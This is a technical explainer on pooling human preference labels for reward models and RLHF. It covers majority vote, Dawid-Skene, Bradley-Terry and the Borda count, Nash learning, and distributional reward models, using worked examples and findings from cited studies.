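| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| Pick one rating at random | −0.146 |
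| Keep only items with full consensus | −0.039 |

The majority vote did only slightly better than one rating picked at random. If most of the disagreement were error, the vote should have removed much of it and done better than that. Averaging reduced toxicity about 95% as much as keeping every rating did. The consensus rule discards every disputed item, so it may have done poorly partly because it had less data. Lower toxicity shows that the graded information helped reduce toxicity, but not that the model represents its raters better.

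### Weighting raters by reliability

A majority vote counts a careless rater's label as much as a careful rater's. With an answer key, a developer could measure each rater's accuracy and weight their votes accordingly. The Dawid-Skene method (1979) estimates accuracy without a key, from the pattern of agreement between raters.

It assumes that every item has one true label and that each rater has fixed habits of error. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) spells out a further assumption, that raters err independently of one another once the true label is given. A table called a confusion matrix describes each rater's habits. Its entry $\theta_m(j \mid k)$ is the probability that rater $m$ answers $j$ when the truth is $k$. The procedure then goes as follows:

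1. Guess the true label of each item, usually by majority vote.
2. Compare each rater's labels with these guesses and fill in that rater's confusion matrix.
3. Recompute the probability of each possible true label, using the new matrices.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

Step 3 uses the formula

$$P(y_i = k \mid \text{labels}) \;\propto\; \pi_k \prod_m \theta_m(z_{im} \mid k)$$

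where $y_i$ is the true label of item $i$, $z_{im}$ is the label that rater $m$ gave it, and $\pi_k$ is how common label $k$ is overall. As *Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing* (2019) explains, taking logarithms turns this into a weighted vote. With two equally common labels, a rater who is right with probability $p$ on both gets the weight $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. That is 1.39 for someone who is right 80% of the time and 0.41 for someone who is right 60% of the time, so one 80% rater outweighs three 60% raters. A rater who guesses gets zero. One who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, and the method counts that person's vote for A as evidence for B.

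*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends Dawid-Skene when raters have different patterns of error. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) shows its benefit in a simulation with twelve raters, two of whom were wrong more often than right. With five labels per item, Dawid-Skene recovered 94.4% of the true labels and majority vote recovered 87.3%. Replacing the two bad raters with mediocre ones cut the advantage to between 3.0 and 3.5 percentage points. The advantage was largest, at 8.7 to 10.8 points, when raters' error rates depended on the true label, which majority vote can't take into account.

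Li (2019), in *Truth Inference at Scale*, found that crowdsourced datasets often have five or more labels per item and mostly reliable raters. On such data, majority vote beat most methods that weight labels by estimated rater reliability, because there were few unreliable raters to find.

A more serious problem arises when raters disagree for reasons other than error. Suppose ten raters judge the same large set of pairs. Half the pairs have a clearly better answer. On the other half, six raters prefer the long answer and four prefer the short one. All ten click the wrong button 10% of the time. The table shows a simplified version of the procedure, which estimates one accuracy per rater and settles each pair before the next round, breaking ties at random.

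| Labels used as the truth | Six raters who like long answers | Four raters who like short answers | Disputed pairs labeled "long" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | accuracy 85%, weight 1.7 | accuracy 60%, weight 0.4 | 79% |
| Weighted vote, first round | accuracy 90%, weight 2.2 | accuracy 51%, weight 0.0 | 98% |

After one round of weighting, four careful raters get zero weight, as if they had chosen at random. Their votes don't count even on the undisputed pairs, where they are right 90% of the time. If three quarters of the pairs were in dispute, their estimated accuracy would fall to about 30% and their weight to about −0.8, so each of their votes for a short answer would count in favor of the long one.

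Munir and colleagues call this way of thinking about raters the "noisy sensor" fallacy. It is a fallacy when a question has no single true label, because the method assumes there is one and can't detect by itself when that assumption is false. The reasoning is sound for questions with a factual answer, such as who is president of South Africa, since some people really are less reliable judges of those.

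The developer can check whether the supposedly unreliable raters are answering at random by measuring how often they agree with each other. Two raters choosing at random would match half the time. Any two of the four raters who like short answers match 82% of the time, as often as any two of the other six. Their "errors" fall on the same comparisons, which violates the assumption that raters err independently and suggests that the four share a preference, or at least a reading of the task.

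In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) demonstrated the problem with 150 simulated raters, split 80/20 into two groups. They varied the share of items on which the groups truly differed. Majority vote, Dawid-Skene and three related methods recovered the larger group's labels well throughout, but got more of the smaller group's labels wrong as the groups differed on more items.

NUTMEG allows each group of raters to have its own true label for an item and judges raters against their own group. In one simulation, its estimates of raters' competence correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a popular descendant of Dawid-Skene. However, NUTMEG requires each rater's group as input, and small groups need many labels. In another simulation, five labels per item recovered 92% of the labels of a group with 30% of the raters, but a group with 10% needed more than 15.

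On real politeness ratings, models trained on NUTMEG's labels matched each group's opinions better than models trained on majority-vote labels. On offensiveness ratings, the choice of method made no significant difference, and Ivey and colleagues suspect that those ratings didn't vary systematically by group. A preference for short answers may not vary by demographic group either, in which case the developer would have to infer the groups from the labels.

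Some developers remove low-scoring raters altogether, but Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) found in *Balancing Quality and Variation* that common reliability scores often flag dissenters instead of spammers.

### Who loses the vote

Overruling raters matters more when some are overruled more often than others, as Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021) found in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*. They measured how well each rater agreed with the majority label on eight text-labeling tasks. 27 of 82 raters had a kappa below 0.3 when judging whether a text expressed disgust, and more than 450 of 1,481 had similarly low agreement when judging whether a text was positive or negative.

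Some of these people may have been careless, so the researchers also compared demographic groups on the second task. White raters had an average kappa of 0.42 with the majority label and Black raters 0.37, a statistically significant difference. Men and women did not differ significantly, and neither did conservatives, moderates and liberals. The racial gap was small compared with the variation within each group, where the standard deviation was about 0.26, so race would be a poor predictor of how often the vote overruled a particular rater.

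*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) suggests that who gets outvoted under majority vote depends on who is in the rater pool. The researchers learned rules that predict when a group of raters calls an item unsafe, and for most demographic groups they found rules that flag items the majority had labeled safe. These rules captured less of the disagreement for women, white raters, graduates and Gen Z, who were the largest groups in their categories and whose views were already closer to the majority's. In their review of annotation practice, Munir and colleagues conclude that majority vote typically defaults to a Western, white, male perspective, which is a stronger claim than these results support. However, the rules can only add reasons to call something unsafe, so the analysis misses items that a group finds harmless and the majority flags.

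The smallest groups of raters are the most easily outvoted, and they are also the hardest to study. Munir and colleagues cite a finding that 42% of experiments exclude minorities by dropping categories with few people. Prabhakaran and colleagues left out groups with fewer than 50 raters. This makes statistical sense, but it means their results don't cover groups such as the two Middle Eastern raters in their data.

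*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examines HateXplain, a hate speech dataset in which three raters mark each post as hateful, offensive or normal. Raters disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. Among the disputed posts in the test set, 42.6% divided raters only between "hateful" and "offensive", more than the one third expected if disputes were spread evenly across the three pairs of labels.

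A model trained on majority labels matched the majority label on 80.1% of test posts where raters agreed unanimously and 57.9% of those where they disagreed. Much of this drop may come from the test labels. If 60% of the rater pool would choose one label and 40% the other, then when three raters split two to one, the majority picks the more popular label only 60% of the time. A model that always predicted the more popular label would therefore match the vote on 60% of such posts. More worryingly, the model's confidence averaged 71% on the hateful-or-offensive posts it got "wrong", as if the correct label were fairly clear.

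Muhumuza and colleagues also looked at the words raters had highlighted to justify their labels. Raters who disagreed about a post had usually highlighted many of the same words, so they had probably read it properly but applied different thresholds. But the data include three raters per post and no information about who they were, so they can't show that any particular group's values lost out, despite the paper's title.

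### When several answers are acceptable

A vote can also discard an answer that most raters would have accepted. *Hidden Consensus* gives the example of the question of when Malaysia became independent. Both 1957, when Malaya gained independence, and 1963, when Malaya joined other territories to form Malaysia, are defensible, but a single label keeps only one.

In *Hidden Consensus*, 20 Malaysian participants judged AI answers to 107 prompts on locally sensitive subjects such as religion, language and work. Each prompt had three answers, and three participants marked each answer as acceptable or not. For 85 prompts (79%), a majority accepted at least two answers. The researchers take this as evidence that distinct cultural, regional and historical viewpoints coexist, and that choosing a single best answer hides them.

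A simple calculation supports only part of this. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 answers they rated, or 64.9%. If every rating had been an independent draw at that rate, an answer would have won a majority with probability

$$0.649^3 + 3 \times 0.649^2 \times 0.351 \approx 0.717$$

and a prompt would have had at least two such answers with probability

$$0.717^3 + 3 \times 0.717^2 \times 0.283 \approx 0.805$$

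That is about 86 of the 107 prompts, almost exactly the number in the study. Random draws would have produced about 20 prompts with two or more unanimously accepted answers, compared with the study's 23. So the 79% follows from people finding most answers acceptable, and would look the same if culture had played no part.

Any two majorities in a panel of three share at least one person, so whenever two answers each won majority support, at least one person had accepted both. Participants accepted more than one answer 70% of the time. This looks more like broad tolerance among participants than a split into rival camps, each with its own answer.

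The way the researchers broke ties may explain why answer A was the single winner on 57 prompts, B on 36 and C on 14, although B had the most acceptances overall. There was no unique winner on 44 prompts. If ties went to the earlier letter, independent ratings would give A about 56 wins, B about 31 and C about 19.

Participants may still hold distinct viewpoints. Their written reasons suggest some, as when they accepted an interpretation of a village proverb as a gentle invitation instead of an insult. To demonstrate distinct viewpoints, a study would need enough people from each background to show that those who share a background accept the same answers, and that these differ from the answers everyone else accepts. This study does support Lambert's point that a rejected answer may be perfectly fine.

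### The case for majority rule

Sometimes the developer still has to choose. For example, a company may want one policy for all its users on whether its chatbot will discuss an election. If 60% of the relevant people want one policy and 40% want the other, following the majority overrules the fewest people.

May's theorem also supports majority rule. It shows that, with two options, majority rule is the only rule that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and lets one extra vote break a tie without ever counting against the option it supports. The theorem doesn't assume that there is a right answer, so it applies to the 60/40 pool, where Condorcet's argument fails. Reliability weighting and a company's veto both treat voters unequally. That may be justified when some people know more than others, but not when the question is simply what people want.

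Votes are also harder to manipulate than averages. When scores are averaged, a rater can gain more influence than raters who score honestly by giving 100 to a slightly better answer and 0 to the other. Exaggerating doesn't help in a vote between two answers because every vote counts equally.

The argument for majority vote is weaker when the minority has much more at stake, or when the same people lose every time. It also covers only two options. Suppose the 60% who prefer A would be content with B, while the 40% who prefer B find A unacceptable. B is then acceptable to everyone, but A still wins the vote. A developer can discover this by asking raters whether each answer is acceptable as well as which is better. If the developer keeps the individual labels alongside the winner, as Prabhakaran and colleagues recommend for published datasets, anyone who later disagrees with the rule can apply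 a different one.

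## Pooling comparisons with the Bradley-Terry model

A developer can also skip the vote, train the reward model on every rater's label, and leave the Bradley-Terry formula to settle the disagreement. Suppose the dataset contains only the A–B pair from the 60/40 pool, and A's score leads B's by $d$. The average penalty per label is then

$$-0.6\,\log\sigma(d) - 0.4\,\log\sigma(-d)$$

This is smallest where $\sigma(d) = 0.6$, which gives $d = \ln(0.6/0.4) = \ln 1.5$, or about 0.41. A more lopsided split gives a larger lead, about 2.20 for a 90/10 split.

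Majority labels lose this information, because a 51/49 split produces the same label as a unanimous vote and so has the same effect on the scores. The majority of a large panel always prefers A, so the second term disappears, and the rest of the penalty keeps falling as $d$ grows. The lead therefore grows until something else stops it, such as the end of training.

Even with every label included, a score lead of 0.41, which corresponds to a 60–40 split, doesn't show which raters preferred which response. Across many prompts, the lead is the same whether the minority is always the same group of raters or a different 40% each time.

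After reinforcement learning, the model's outputs may no longer reflect the size of the split either. In theory, the trained model's odds of writing A instead of B are the frozen copy's odds multiplied by $e^{d/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the weight of the penalty for drifting from that copy. If the frozen copy writes A and B equally often and $\tau$ is 1, the trained model writes A 60% of the time, which happens to match the pool. If $\tau$ is 0.1, the odds become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and the model writes A 98% of the time. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that strong optimization can magnify mistakes that look minor in the reward model.

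### The Borda count

Adding the third answer changes the result. If the dataset covers all three pairs equally often, the best-fitting score for B is 0.31 above A's, and the score for C is 1.24 below A's.

| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first answer | Share the fitted scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

The model now predicts that most raters prefer B to A, although 60% prefer A. More labels wouldn't help, because this calculation already uses the exact shares. No single scale fits all three shares. Everyone prefers B to C, which puts B far above C, so A can't be slightly above both.

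Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that the fitted scores always rank answers by their Borda count, named after an 18th-century French voting theorist. An answer's Borda count is the average share of raters who prefer it to each of the other answers:

- A: (0.6 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.6
- B: (0.4 + 1.0) / 2 = 0.7
- C: (0.4 + 0) / 2 = 0.2

The proof is short. At the best fit, nudging any score up or down can't reduce the penalty, so its derivative is zero. For each answer $y$ this means

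$$\sum_{z \neq y} \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big) = \sum_{z \neq y} P(y \succ z)$$

The left side adds up the answer's predicted win rates, and the right side adds up its actual ones. For A, 0.42 + 0.78 and 0.6 + 0.6 both equal 1.2. If we count each answer's comparison with itself as half a win on both sides, the left side becomes the same increasing function of $r(y)$ for every answer, so an answer that wins more often must have a higher score.

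The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent pairs, and a model that can give each answer any score. It doesn't require several raters per pair, because the probability that a randomly chosen rater favors an answer equals the share of raters who prefer it. The theorem therefore also describes the usual dataset with one label per pair, at least as an idealization. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that DPO follows the Borda count too.

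Bradley-Terry pooling therefore differs from majority rule. A majority prefers A to either rival, but B gets the highest score. If the developer first takes a majority vote on each pair and then fits scores to the winners, the order becomes A, B, C. Halpern and colleagues identify this procedure with the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. Taking the votes first looks like routine data cleaning, but it changes the answer the developer trains the model to write from B to A.

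### How the other answers affect the result

When only A and B are compared, A leads. Adding comparisons with C puts B ahead, even though C is no rater's favorite and no rater has changed their mind about A and B. This happens because B beats C every time, while A beats C only 60% of the time.

The result also depends on how often C appears. Suppose the developer draws both answers in each pair at random, and C makes up a share $p_C$ of the draws. If an answer paired with itself counts as a tie, B's average win rate exceeds A's by $0.5\,p_C - 0.1$. B therefore wins if C makes up more than 20% of the draws, and A wins if C makes up less.

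Paraphrases can shift this balance. If the dataset contains four near-identical versions of A, one B and one C, then C makes up only a sixth of the draws and A wins again. Halpern and colleagues argue that this problem is especially likely with language models, which tend to produce many versions of the same answer. They describe a remedy from Procaccia and colleagues that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble others. With this remedy, developers do not have to remove every near-duplicate, but they need a measure of how similar two answers are.

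Shirali and colleagues looked for this effect in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, treating the response options as the competing answers. They estimated how much different groups of respondents valued each option, then calculated Borda counts under different sampling frequencies. In 306 questions (20%), some choice of frequencies changed the ranking, and in 136 it changed the winner. Half of the 306 rankings changed when less than 23% of the draws were moved from some options to others. The ranking stayed the same in the other 80% of questions, but survey questions have a short, fixed list of options, whereas a language model can give an unlimited number of answers.

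Public leaderboards have a similar weakness. Chatbot Arena, where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models, also fits a Bradley-Terry model to the votes. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) warn in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that Chatbot Arena's rankings may depend on which models it pairs, and the site shows new and highly ranked models more often than others.

### Strength of feeling

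Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. Most feedback favors other content over information about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less.

Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of users lose 1 unit of benefit when an answer mentions the grant, because they have to read past it, and the other 20%, the low-income students, gain 10. Including it gives an average benefit of 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = 1.2 units per user. But 80% of the labels favor leaving it out, so the answer without the grant gets a Bradley-Terry score that is higher by ln 4, or about 1.39. The labels don't record how much each user gains or loses, so they would be the same if the low-income students gained 1,000 units each. A majority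 vote would make the same choice, so the error comes from the labels rather than the rule for pooling them.

Preference labels cannot always show which answer people value more on average, however the labels are analyzed. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two populations. In the first, half the people value answer B 3 units more than A and the other half value it 1 unit less, so B is better by 1 on average. In the second, half value B 1 unit more and half value it 3 units less, so B is worse by 1 on average. Both populations produce the same 50/50 labels, so any method that picks an answer from those labels is wrong about one of the populations.

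Labels can reveal little about how strong preferences are, even when people with weaker preferences choose less consistently. Suppose each user in the college example follows their own Bradley-Terry model, with their gain or loss as the score difference. The 80% now choose the grant information 27% of the time, and the 20% choose it almost always, so it gets 41.5% of the votes. If the low-income students gained 5 units instead of 10, the average benefit would fall from 1.2 to 0.2, but the share of votes would only drop to 41.4%. The logistic curve is nearly flat for gains this large, so a strong preference and a very strong one produce almost the same votes. Shirali and colleagues prove more generally that anonymous labels can't reveal the ranking by average utility when the probability of choosing an option rises gradually with its benefit.

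According to Siththaranjan and colleagues, Bradley-Terry scores rank answers by average utility if raters' departures from each answer's average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer, under a mild further condition. Roughly, every answer has to be equally divisive. They also give a counterexample that closely resembles the 60/40 pool. Answer A has a utility of 10 for 60% of people and 0 for the rest, B has a utility of 3 for 90% and 1 for the rest, and C has a utility of 2 for everyone. A's average utility is 6, against 2.8 for B and 2 for C, and a majority prefers A to either of the others. B still has the highest Borda count, 0.65 to A's 0.60.

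### Reasons to misreport

The 60% who like A best have a reason to lie. If they all claim to prefer C to B, B's Borda count falls from 0.7 to 0.4, C's rises to 0.5, and A wins with 0.6. They don't need to coordinate, because A wins if slightly more than a third of them lie.

The other 40% prefer both B and C to A, so if they expect the larger camp to lower B's score, they can help C by also claiming to prefer it to B. C then wins every comparison with B and comes first with a Borda count of 0.7, even though every rater actually prefers B to C.

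Siththaranjan and colleagues present this incentive as a vulnerability of RLHF, but how much it matters depends on who provides the labels. A contractor who sees random pairs usually has no stake in the result, and would have to guess which other answers are competing and how other people will vote. Users rating a chatbot's political answers have more reason to manipulate the result, as do companies whose models appear on a public leaderboard. Nearly every voting rule with three or more options allows some manipulation of this kind, so switching rules would not remove the problem.

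### Trained reward models on contested pairs

In theory, then, a reward model trained on all labels should at least produce smaller score gaps on pairs where raters disagreed than on pairs where they agreed. Zhang and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning a language model with 8 billion parameters on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, once with majority labels and once with every individual label. On held-out pairs, they recorded the probability the reward model gave to whichever answer it scored higher. A value of 0.5 means the model scored both answers equally.

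| Held-out pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rater preferred the losing answer | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| Most raters called a tie | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 |
| Diverging preferences | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| Diverging, with significant preferences on both sides | 0.820 | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.694 |

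With majority labels, the MultiPref model was slightly more confident on diverging pairs than on agreed ones. Training on all labels lowered its confidence by about as much on the agreed pairs (0.117) as on the diverging ones (0.135). It ended up more confident on the agreed pairs, as expected, but only by 0.006. In HelpSteer2, keeping all labels widened the difference between the two groups from 0.029 to 0.040. The samples are small, with 127 agreed and 178 diverging pairs in MultiPref, so the exact differences don't mean much, but neither dataset shows the large contrast that the theory predicts.

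Zhang and colleagues conclude that standard reward models pick a side when people disagree. This is clearly true of the models trained on majority labels. With all labels, the agreed pairs may be the bigger problem. If three of four raters prefer an answer, 0.75 is an accurate prediction, so an average of 0.663 on diverging pairs may not be far off. An average of 0.669 on pairs where nobody preferred the other answer is much too low. (The averages don't show how often the model backed the answer that most raters rejected, so some of its confidence on diverging pairs may still be misplaced.)

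The calculation with $\ln 1.5$ assumes that the model can adjust the scores of one particular pair. Keeping all the labels may have helped so little because, on held-out pairs, the model has to predict from the text alone how much raters will agree, and then express this through the same scores that rank the answers. If 60% of raters like longer answers, the model may learn to add a little to the score for each extra paragraph, and then give a very long answer a large lead over a short one. The other 40% still won't prefer the long answer, and the extra length may well annoy them more. This would explain why confidence was higher on pairs with significant preferences on both sides than on diverging pairs in general, although Zhang and colleagues didn't test the explanation.

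As the three-answer example shows, some patterns of agreement also don't fit on a single scale. A bigger model or more labels might improve the guesses about new pairs but would not remove this limit.

### Is Borda a bad rule?

Nobody seems to have chosen the Borda count for RLHF on purpose, but it has advantages. Halpern and colleagues explain that it favors answers with broad acceptance over answers with narrower but stronger support. B is an example of a broadly accepted answer, since no rater in the 60/40 pool puts it last. The Borda count also uses only each rater's ranking, so every rater has the same influence however strongly they feel. This is bad for the low-income students in the college example, but it also prevents a small group with extreme preferences from overruling everyone else, an outcome that Siththaranjan and colleagues say could be quite dangerous.

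Critics answer that favoring broadly acceptable responses rewards blandness. Shirali and colleagues call this "mediocrity promotion" and illustrate it with three equally large groups of readers. The first group values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. The second has the reverse preferences, and the third values the medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries each average 1.33 and medium ones average 1, but DPO favors the medium ones.

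DPO's choice of the medium summary isn't obviously wrong here. Two of the three groups prefer it to a long summary, and two prefer it to a short one, so it would win a majority vote against either. It also gives every reader something, while a long summary gives two thirds of them nothing. The example shows that the Borda count doesn't maximize average utility, but this is a serious objection only if average utility is the right goal. Averaging utilities also requires one person's 4 to mean the same as another's, which is as hard to establish for utilities as for raw scores.

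The dependence on other answers is harder to defend. Whether B ranks above A should not depend on how many versions of C someone sampled, and no view about compromise or intensity of preference justifies that dependence.

Real reward models may also lack a guarantee that the Borda count provides. If everyone prefers B to C, then B always has the higher count. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, show that this can fail when the score has to be a weighted sum of fixed features. The following version of their example treats the two features as length and clarity:

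| Answer | Length | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1 |
| Second | 1 | 1 |
| Third | 0 | 0 |

Most raters value brevity and clarity equally, so they rank the answers first, second, third. The rest care only about brevity and rank them in reverse. Because the two rankings are opposite, the best-fitting scores are evenly spaced. The answers' lengths are evenly spaced too, so the model puts all its weight on length and none on clarity. If we add a version of the third answer that is slightly shorter and clearer by a larger amount, every rater prefers it to the original, but the model gives it a lower score because it is shorter.

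Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, prove that more flexible models can fail in the same way, including polynomials of any fixed degree and simple neural networks of any fixed width of at least two units. For weighted sums, they prove that the guarantee does hold in an idealized setting where the compared answers differ equally often in every direction and by equal amounts, which suggests that choosing pairs more carefully could help. But developers usually train the features along with the weights, and none of these proofs shows how often a large reward model contradicts a unanimous preference in practice.

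### Alternatives to the Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, among rules that give points for each place in a rater's ranking, only the Borda count can be computed from pairwise shares. A developer with anonymous comparisons can't, for example, count how many raters put an answer first. But rules based on which answer the majority prefers in each pair can still be computed. Ge and colleagues construct one from the Copeland rule that respects unanimous preferences and reproduces the majority's ranking whenever a weighted sum of features can express it. They also prove that a rule using only majority preferences must sometimes violate a unanimous preference in their setting, so training on majority labels is not enough to guarantee that unanimous preferences are respected.

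In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) replace the single score with a preference model that reads two answers together and predicts the share of people who prefer the first. This model can represent the 60%, 60% and 100% of the 60/40 pool exactly. The researchers then look for a language model whose answers are preferred at least half the time, on average, over those of any other language model. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) also keeps the pairwise shares, as a weighted graph.

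Nash learning differs most from Bradley-Terry pooling when majorities form a cycle. In an example from Munos and colleagues, the preferences of three types of people form a cycle among three answers. If one type makes up 30.3% of the population and the others about 34.8% each, training on Bradley-Terry scores alone makes the model give one answer every time. The Nash solution gives two of the answers 34.8% of the time each and the third 30.3% of the time. A small change in the population changes the Nash solution's percentages slightly, but can switch the Bradley-Terry model to a different answer.

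The 60/40 pool has no cycle. A majority prefers A to each rival, so without a penalty for drifting, Nash learning produces a model that always answers A, and the 40% always get the answer they like least. The method follows majorities consistently but does not represent minorities. Developers who want the compromise answer B would do better with the Borda count.

Gölz and colleagues compare the two methods by how much average utility each can lose in the worst case. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each user follows their own Bradley-Terry model, with a parameter $\beta$ for how decisively people choose. At $\beta = 5$, a user who gets 1 from one answer and 0 from the other picks the better answer 99.3% of the time. The best achievable average utility is then at most

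$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}} \approx 2.53$$

times what Nash learning achieves. No rule can guarantee a better ratio if each user gives one comparison and there are many possible answers, even with unlimited users. For the Borda count the worst case is higher than 2.53 but at most the square of it, about 6.4.

The gap widens when the trained model has to stay close to the frozen copy, because the worst case for RLHF then grows exponentially with $\beta$ while the bound for Nash learning stays the same. This happens when most comparisons involve an answer that the language model hardly ever writes. The scores then mainly reflect how other answers fare against that one, and may put the answers the model does write in the wrong order. This matters for developers who train on pairs written by older or different models. But the proof uses an extreme mismatch between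 the compared answers and the ones the model writes, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can get when the compared answers come from the frozen copy itself. The bounds also describe the worst possible population, so they don't show how much a typical developer would gain by switching to Nash learning.

Getting closer to average utility requires more information about raters. Shirali and colleagues show that linking two labels from the same person is enough to estimate how much utilities vary between people, and to partly correct DPO for it. If every type of rater labels every pair and each type follows a Bradley-Terry model, training only on unanimous labels can recover the average exactly, because the odds that all types choose A instead of B depend on the sum of their utility differences. In an experiment with three simulated types who preferred different lengths, this method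 raised a reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9%, and DPO's from 67.4% to 71.7%.

The method relies on raters sometimes changing their answer to the same comparison. In the 60/40 pool they never do, so they would never label A and B unanimously. The method also discards every disputed label. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types of rater, no DPO-style training objective of the kind they study can use those labels and still be guaranteed to find the average. They suggest training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores, which uses the disputed labels but requires the developer to know which type of rater gave each one.

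## Predicting a distribution of scores

A Bradley-Terry reward model gives each answer one score, so it can represent disagreement only by moving two scores closer together. A distributional reward model predicts a spread of scores for each answer, which should ideally match the scores that different raters would give. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed two such models in their 2023 paper, which also links Bradley-Terry pooling to the Borda count.

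### A mean and a spread for each answer

The mean-and-variance model outputs two numbers for each answer, a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. It treats the score from a randomly chosen rater as a draw from a bell curve (a normal distribution) with that mean and spread. A rater prefers A if the draw for A is higher than the draw for B. If the draws are independent, their difference also follows a bell curve, with mean $\mu_A - \mu_B$ and variance $\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2$, so

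$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below $z$. The loss for a label favoring A is minus the logarithm of this probability. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone described the underlying model in 1927. If every answer had the same spread, its predictions would be very close to Bradley-Terry's, because the normal and logistic curves have similar shapes. The two models come apart when some answers divide people more than others.

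In the 60/40 pool, A divides people and B and C don't. Means of 2.5, 0 and −0.5 for A, B and C, with standard deviations of 10, 0.1 and 0.1, fit the pool well:

| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first answer | Bradley-Terry predicts | Mean-and-variance model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% | 60% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% | 62% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% | almost 100% |

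B and C are half a point apart, and the scores for each vary so little that the higher-scoring one wins nearly every comparison between them. A's scores vary so widely that its chance of beating B is almost the same as its chance of beating C.

A has the highest mean, so a developer who ranks answers by their means trains the model to write A. A cautious developer can rank them by a low percentile instead. The score that a share $q$ of raters fall below is $\mu + \Phi^{-1}(q)\,\sigma$. At the 10th percentile, A scores −10.3, B −0.1 and C −0.6, so B ranks first. It does so at every percentile below about the 40th, since 40% of the pool likes A less than B.

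In this model, the answer that most raters prefer always gets the higher mean, because $\Phi$ exceeds one half exactly when $\mu_A$ exceeds $\mu_B$. The means therefore don't measure average benefit, and in the college-admissions example the answer that mentions the Pell Grant still gets the lower mean. The model also can't fit majorities that form a cycle, where most raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

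### Fixed score levels

The categorical model drops the bell curve. It sets up $n$ evenly spaced score levels $u_1 < \dots < u_n$ and predicts the probability $p(u_i \mid A)$ that a rater puts answer A at each level. The probability that A beats B adds up all the combinations in which A's level is higher, and counts equal levels as half a win:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} p(u_i \mid A)\,p(u_j \mid B)\,w_{ij}, \qquad w_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 & u_i > u_j \\ \tfrac12 & u_i = u_j \\ 0 & u_i < u_j \end{cases}$$

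The loss is again the negative log probability of the observed label. Four levels are enough to fit the 60/40 pool exactly. A gets the highest level with probability 0.6 and the lowest with probability 0.4, B always gets the second-highest, and C always gets the third-highest.

If the levels run from 0 to 1, A's mean is 0.6 and B's is 0.67, so B now leads. But with ten levels, the model could fit the labels equally well by putting B at 2/9 and C at 1/9, and B's mean would then be far below A's. The comparisons show only that B lies somewhere between A's two values. B has the higher 10th percentile in both cases, so the cautious ranking is more reliable here than the ranking by means.

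Siththaranjan and colleagues used ten score levels. They also added a small bonus for spreading probability across levels to stabilize training, so part of the predicted spread comes from that bonus and not from the raters.

### Merging two sets of labels

The 2023 experiment tested whether such models can be used to detect that information is missing from the data. Raters chose the more helpful answer in one part of Anthropic's HH dataset and the less harmful one in the other. A reward model trained on both parts has no input showing which question the rater was answering. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the labels but isn't in the model's input, such as the question the rater was asked or the rater's identity.

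At first the models could guess the question from the prompt, because most of the harmful requests were in the harmlessness part. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. They then fine-tuned a language model with 7 billion parameters and measured explained variance:

$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\mu)}{\mathrm{Var}(\mu) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}$$

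This is the share of all variation in scores that comes from differences between answers. The rest comes from the spread within each answer. For the fitted 60/40 pool, the share is only about 0.05 because A's spread is much larger than the gaps between the means.

| Training labels | $r^2$, mean-and-variance | $r^2$, categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
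| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Merging the labels lowered explained variance in both models, as it should, but a single value is hard to interpret. The mean-and-variance model scores 0.53 on the merged labels, and the categorical model scores the same on harmlessness alone. A developer who gets 0.53 needs to compare it with other values, such as the explained variance for each batch of labels separately, and so must already suspect how the labels might divide.

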